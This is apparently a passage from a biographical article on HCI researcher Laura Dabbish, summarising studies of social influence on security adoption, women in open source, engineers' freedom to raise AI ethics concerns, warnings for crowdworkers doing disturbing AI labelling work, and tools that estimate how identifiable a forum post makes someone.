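The message seems to have drawn people's attention without doing anything more to persuade them. Das and colleagues attributed the benefit to awareness, and a follow-up survey supported them. But the groups of people who explored were not equivalent. The count may have drawn in users who cared less about security to begin with. If so, an equal adoption rate would mean that it also persuaded some of them. The 2022 review, which Dabbish and Hong co-wrote, uses the Facebook messages as an example of a prompt that supplies motivation, so the team has described the effect both as awareness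 and as motivation.

### When friends put people off

In a second Facebook study, the same four researchers traced how the three features spread through the social networks of 1.5 million people. According to the GVU Center's *Research by Georgia Tech Alumni, Students and Faculty* (2015), having more friends who used a feature made a person more likely to adopt it only if others could see it in use, it suited people's social lives, or many of the person's friends already had it.

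For two-factor authentication, the effect was negative for the vast majority of people. In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, Das suggests that the first people to adopt a security tool tend to be unusually worried about security, and that others avoid the tool because they come to see it as something for paranoid people. *The Effect of Social Influence on Security Sensitivity*, by Das, Kim and colleagues, provides some support for this, reporting that experts were reluctant to give security advice in case they seemed "nutty". Das acknowledges that nobody had tested the hypothesis in a randomised experiment.

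The two Facebook results don't contradict each other. The 2014 messages told people something they mostly could not have seen for themselves, and the researchers decided who received which message. The 2015 study observed what happened without any message, so people with a few security-minded friends may also have differed from others in other ways. Still, it suggests that a site should be careful about announcing that three of someone's friends use a feature. Social proof also doesn't work on every decision about software. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, describe its effect on software downloads as a "(non)-impact".

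In *A Typology of Perceived Triggers for End-User Security and Privacy Behaviors*, Das, Dabbish and Hong (2019) asked 852 people what had led to their most recent security and privacy actions, 1,947 in all. Social triggers, such as a friend's warning or someone else's bad experience, were the most common prompts for new behaviour. These self-reports may overstate social influence, because a friend's story is easier to remember than a gradual change of mind.

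Designers have been slow to use any of this. In *SoK*, Wu, Edwards and Das (2022) reviewed about 100 studies and concluded that most security tools are still designed for a person acting alone. For instance, couples and families share passwords because many accounts offer no better way to share access. Dabbish and Hong tried a different approach with their doctoral student Tianying Chen in *Hacked Time*, a game in which the player travels back in time to stop a friend from being hacked. Dabbish told Futurum that the game increased players' awareness and their confidence in using security techniques.

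Comparing such efforts requires a way to measure attitudes, and Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong (2019) developed one in *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*. Respondents rate their agreement with six statements, such as whether they follow experts' advice and take an interest in security threats. The researchers chose the items using responses from 478 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and a university study pool, then checked the scale on a separate panel of 209 people selected to resemble the US population. People with higher scores reported stronger intentions to act securely and more secure behaviour in the recent past. Because the validation relied on these self-reports, it could not establish how well the scale predicts what people actually do.

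## AI ethics, open source and the present professorship, 2020–2026

In 2020 the Sloan Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon $451,242 for Dabbish to study women's paths through open source projects. Dabbish had already combined interviews with an analysis of social networks on GitHub, and had hypothesized that women on average leave open source sooner than men because the two groups build networks with different structures. The grant paid for Dabbish to extend the work to other parts of open source and to run a pilot study of U.S.-born Black women's experiences.

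The earlier GitHub studies were mostly about code and what people could learn from the record of it. This project used a broader definition of participation and focused particularly on maintainers, whose work keeps open source projects running but is often "invisible", in the Sloan Foundation's word. For example, a list of code changes may not show the time a maintainer spends welcoming newcomers and settling arguments.

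The publications that followed used both interviews and counts. dblp lists a 2022 interview study, *Gender and Participation in Open Source Software Development*, by Hana Frluckaj, Dabbish and colleagues. In 2023 Huilian Sophie Qiu, Dabbish and colleagues measured the share of women among contributors to 20 package manager ecosystems. Package managers install ready-made code that other programs need, so these contributors maintain code used by much other software. Such a count can show where women are scarce, but researchers need interviews to learn why someone left. Dabbish also worked with Qiu on Climate Coach, a dashboard that gives maintainers an overview of how people in their project are getting on, and with Frluckaj on a 2024 study of trans contributors.

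Dabbish also continued to study people who find work through online platforms. Dabbish, Allie Blaising and two others followed the careers of online freelancers over time for a 2020 paper, *Making it Work, or Not*. Blaising and Dabbish published a second study in 2022 on how people manage the move to freelance platforms.

### When engineers feel free to object

With Herbsleb and David Gray Widder, Dabbish studied the people who build software and AI. In 2021, with Alexandra Holloway and Scott Davidoff, they published a case study of trust in an AI tool for space mission software at NASA. In 2022 they examined the limits of "ethical AI" in open source through the case of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos. In 2023 they asked what ethical concerns software engineers have and what they feel able to do about them. They argued that engineers need the collective power to resolve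 ethical problems as well as help identifying them.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) examined what people feel free to criticise in front of their colleagues. Many AI companies have adopted principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency, which can help employees raise concerns the principles cover but can also make any other concern seem out of place. The researchers cited a satirical paper in which a system that turns elderly people into nutritious slurry meets all three principles.

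Companies rarely let outsiders listen to such discussions, and many teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. The researchers therefore asked existing teams to play a card game, *What Could Go Wrong?* In each round, players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

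Sixteen people in four teams took part. Three teams came from two multinational companies, and the fourth was an activist group that campaigned about policing and prison technology. Each team played for 90 minutes, and all but one player gave an interview afterwards.

The company employees said their teams treated only some concerns as relevant. The researchers argued that calling a concern "out of scope" lets a team set it aside without judging whether it is right. Some engineers dismissed a concern as an "edge case" that would never happen. One employee who raised the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting found that people had already been told to use the models and did not want to hear it. Others said discussions moved quickly to technical fixes, which left little room to ask whether the company should build the product at all. Some regarded ethics as the job of a specialist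 committee.

Players' willingness to speak also depended on who was in the room. One player felt free to bring up worker exploitation and the monitoring software on company laptops, but would not have done so in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed. Members of one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. They had worked together on ethics for some time and regarded one another as peers.

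The game made some conversations easier. One man and his teammates built physical systems together and often talked about safety, but he had never told them that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator until a card reading "Random Crashes" prompted him to. Players said, though, that they could speak openly because nothing they said would affect a real product, and one warned that people become defensive as soon as the discussion turns to their own projects.

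Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find allies for later. Nikolas Martelaro, a co-author, had helped design the game, which makes the conclusion about products more credible. Both conclusions rest on what players expected, and the researchers did not return months later to see whether any alliance had lasted or any product had changed. All four teams were used to discussing AI ethics, so people in an ordinary engineering team may feel even less free to object. The researchers cautioned against applying the results to other settings without further study.

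### Why crowdworkers don't get a warning

Some people are paid by the task to look for harm in AI systems. This responsible AI (RAI) content work includes labelling hateful text, moderating disturbing images and "red teaming", which means trying to get a model to produce harmful output. Earlier research has linked such work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Moderators with regular jobs may have access to counselling, but crowdworkers on microtask marketplaces usually work alone.

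Alice Qian, at the HCII, led two studies of whether these workers learn what a task contains before they accept it. Dabbish co-authored both, as did Hong Shen at Carnegie Mellon and Jina Suh at Microsoft Research. A Microsoft fellowship supported the work, and the team did not recruit participants from its sponsors. The papers circulated in 2025 and appeared in 2026, one in a journal and the other at a conference, according to the references in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026).

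*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) opens with a scenario assembled from documented cases. A worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages sent to a suicide hotline, some with graphic references to self-harm. The worker finishes the task but can't sleep for days, and writes that a warning would have kept them from accepting it.

The researchers interviewed 23 task designers, who write and post such tasks. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in academia, and all but one were in the United States. Most had used Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 17 had posted tasks involving hate speech.

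Most of the designers felt some responsibility for the workers, but they had no common standard for when or how to warn them. One assumed anybody who used the internet regularly had already seen such material. Another went through the material with colleagues to agree on how much was too much. Some mentioned hate speech explicitly and explained why it might upset people, while others referred to "sensitive or controversial material" or put "toxicity" in the keywords. One designer thought an accurate description of the task was enough warning.

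Several things discouraged them from disclosing more:

- They worried that warnings and screening would leave them with too few workers or slow the project down.
- They worried about biasing the answers. If a study measures people's spontaneous reactions, telling them what to expect may change the result. One designer avoided Prolific's filter for sensitive tasks because the study needed people who would be somewhat affected by the material.
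- Nobody made them do it. One said that their company had guidelines but that ignoring them would have "no consequences". All the academics said their university ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.
- They often did not find out about the harm. One stopped asking for feedback in the belief that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another used a platform that offered its feedback form only at the end of a task, so anyone who left early in distress never saw it.

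Some designers had found ways around these obstacles. One adapted a survey tool so that a feedback form appeared when a worker tried to leave. Another changed their view of the work after a worker wrote that a task had given him PTSD. But a designer who told workers they could leave at any time acknowledged that those who did would lose their pay.

Qian and colleagues argue that task designers can warn workers and still get good data. They have some evidence from designers, one of whom noticed more short, vague answers when the warning had been inadequate, while others thought that a reputation for honesty attracted careful workers. These are impressions, though, and nobody in the study compared the same task with and without a warning. Warnings may also bias the data in some cases, since people who avoid hate speech may judge it differently from those who don't mind it. The researchers accept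 that some experiments, such as those involving deception, may need a full explanation afterwards instead of a warning. Designers of ordinary labelling jobs seem to have less reason to withhold one.

The interviews probably give a flattering picture. People who agree to discuss workers' well-being may care about it more than most, and they were describing their own conduct. The sample also included few people from large commercial labelling operations, where deadlines may be tighter.

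### What the workers asked for

In the second study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Yang and colleagues held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of two crowdsourcing platforms. They met each person separately for about an hour so that workers could speak without a client or platform manager listening. Participants first described their ideal way of disclosing risk. They then criticised and altered mock-ups that varied in how specific the warning was and how much control it gave the worker or the task designer.

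Workers proposed or supported changes at every stage of the job, and most of them met an objection from someone else.

| What workers wanted | Objection or difficulty |
|---|---|
| A choice at sign-up to avoid sensitive tasks, which the platform would enforce | Platforms could not guarantee to catch every such task |
| Filters for particular kinds of content | Task designers feared a shortage of workers, and some workers feared a shortage of tasks |
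| A check by the platform on each task's warning | One task designer disliked the idea of being "scanned or judged" |
| Freedom to skip a section or stop, with part of the pay | Platforms wanted to avoid large numbers of unfinished tasks |
| Higher pay for disturbing work | Task designers feared that money would tempt people to ignore the warning |
| Pay for feedback | Some expected it to attract insincere complaints |

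Part-payment looks like the most promising of these. It would let workers who need the money use their freedom to stop. One worker who became distressed partway through a task felt there was "no option than to complete it". A task designer said they would still want the data from workers who did not finish.

Filters are harder to get right because people don't agree on what is sensitive. One task designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about the workers, while another thought of the warnings on Netflix. Workers don't always know their own limits, either. One learned from a task showing a violent fight that they never wanted to see injuries. Several workers preferred to decide from a specific warning on each task, which would also leave them more tasks to choose from.

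One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and others thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Low pay does not remove the task designers' serious worry about tempting people, because those who need money already accept tasks that upset them, and at current rates they have to do more of them.

A platform executive suggested telling workers the odds of seeing harmful content, such as one in 100, and letting them choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. This would work only if the platform had enough harmless tasks. Some task designers were open to AI software that would suggest a warning, as long as they could edit the warning and see why the software suggested it.

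Qian and colleagues recommend more specific warnings, better preparation for new workers, and partial payment for those who stop. They also question whether platforms should offer this work as isolated small tasks, and suggest longer, more collaborative jobs that give workers more context and more chances to opt out. They did not build or test any of these designs, so they could not check the task designers' main fear, that specific warnings drive workers away. Their sample is also likely to over-represent people who stayed in this work, so it probably leaves out those whom the work had hurt most.

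Like the ride-hailing drivers, the crowdworkers had to accept or refuse jobs they knew little about, using a screen someone else had designed. But in crowdwork, the task designer often knows exactly what the worker is about to see.

### Telling people how identifiable they are

A 2026 study examined the risk that people could be identified from details they post about their lives on an anonymous forum. AI models can now estimate how many people fit the details in a post. For example, about 170 million women live in the United States, and about 11 million of them play tennis. If a post also gives an age, a town and a particular tennis court, the number may become very small.

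*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined how a website should show such an estimate to someone about to post. Dabbish and Sauvik Das were co-authors, and the research questions followed their 2022 framework, according to which people need awareness, motivation and ability to protect themselves.

The researchers drew comic strips about characters who wanted advice on Reddit but feared exposure. In one, Emma wants help with an ex-partner who is harassing her online. A new tool scans her draft and shows an estimate in one of five forms: the raw number, a meter, a low-to-high label, the risk from particular groups of people, or the effect of each detail in the post. The last panel was blank, and 44 Reddit users each completed three strips by writing what happened next, producing 132 stories.

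In 98 of the stories the character became more aware of the risk, and in 87 the character made moderate edits to the post. In 25 the character gave up on posting, deleted posts or left Reddit. The character escaped identification in 79 stories, but in 18 of those it was because they never posted, so they got no help.

Some participants misunderstood the numbers. One took an estimate of 20 people to mean a one-in-20 chance of exposure and thought the character should feel relieved. Another read an estimate of 100 as the highest possible risk score, although a larger number means the person is harder to identify. No design was reliably more popular than the others.

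Krsek and colleagues recommend that a tool explain in plain language how someone could exploit the details and how it reached its estimate, and that it suggest safer wording that keeps the point of the post. The last recommendation has the best support, because many of the characters who gave up knew they were at risk but could not see how to rewrite the post without making it useless.

The figures describe stories, and real users may behave differently. Each strip began with a character who was already worried, and the researchers asked about the character's risk before asking for an ending, which probably encouraged people to write about risk. The researchers also had no version of the strip without an estimate for comparison. An estimate for the whole population is also a poor guide to the danger from someone like Emma's ex-partner, who could recognise her from details that would mean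 nothing to a stranger.

### The present post

Alongside the joint professorship in the HCII and Heinz College, Dabbish directs the HCII's Connected Experience Lab. The lab studies and builds social technology and new forms of work, according to a World Economic Forum profile from Dabbish's time as an associate professor. Other recent projects listed on dblp include a 2025 study of the challenges facing makers who start businesses. In another 2025 study, young adults exploring careers exchanged letters with an AI model playing their future selves.
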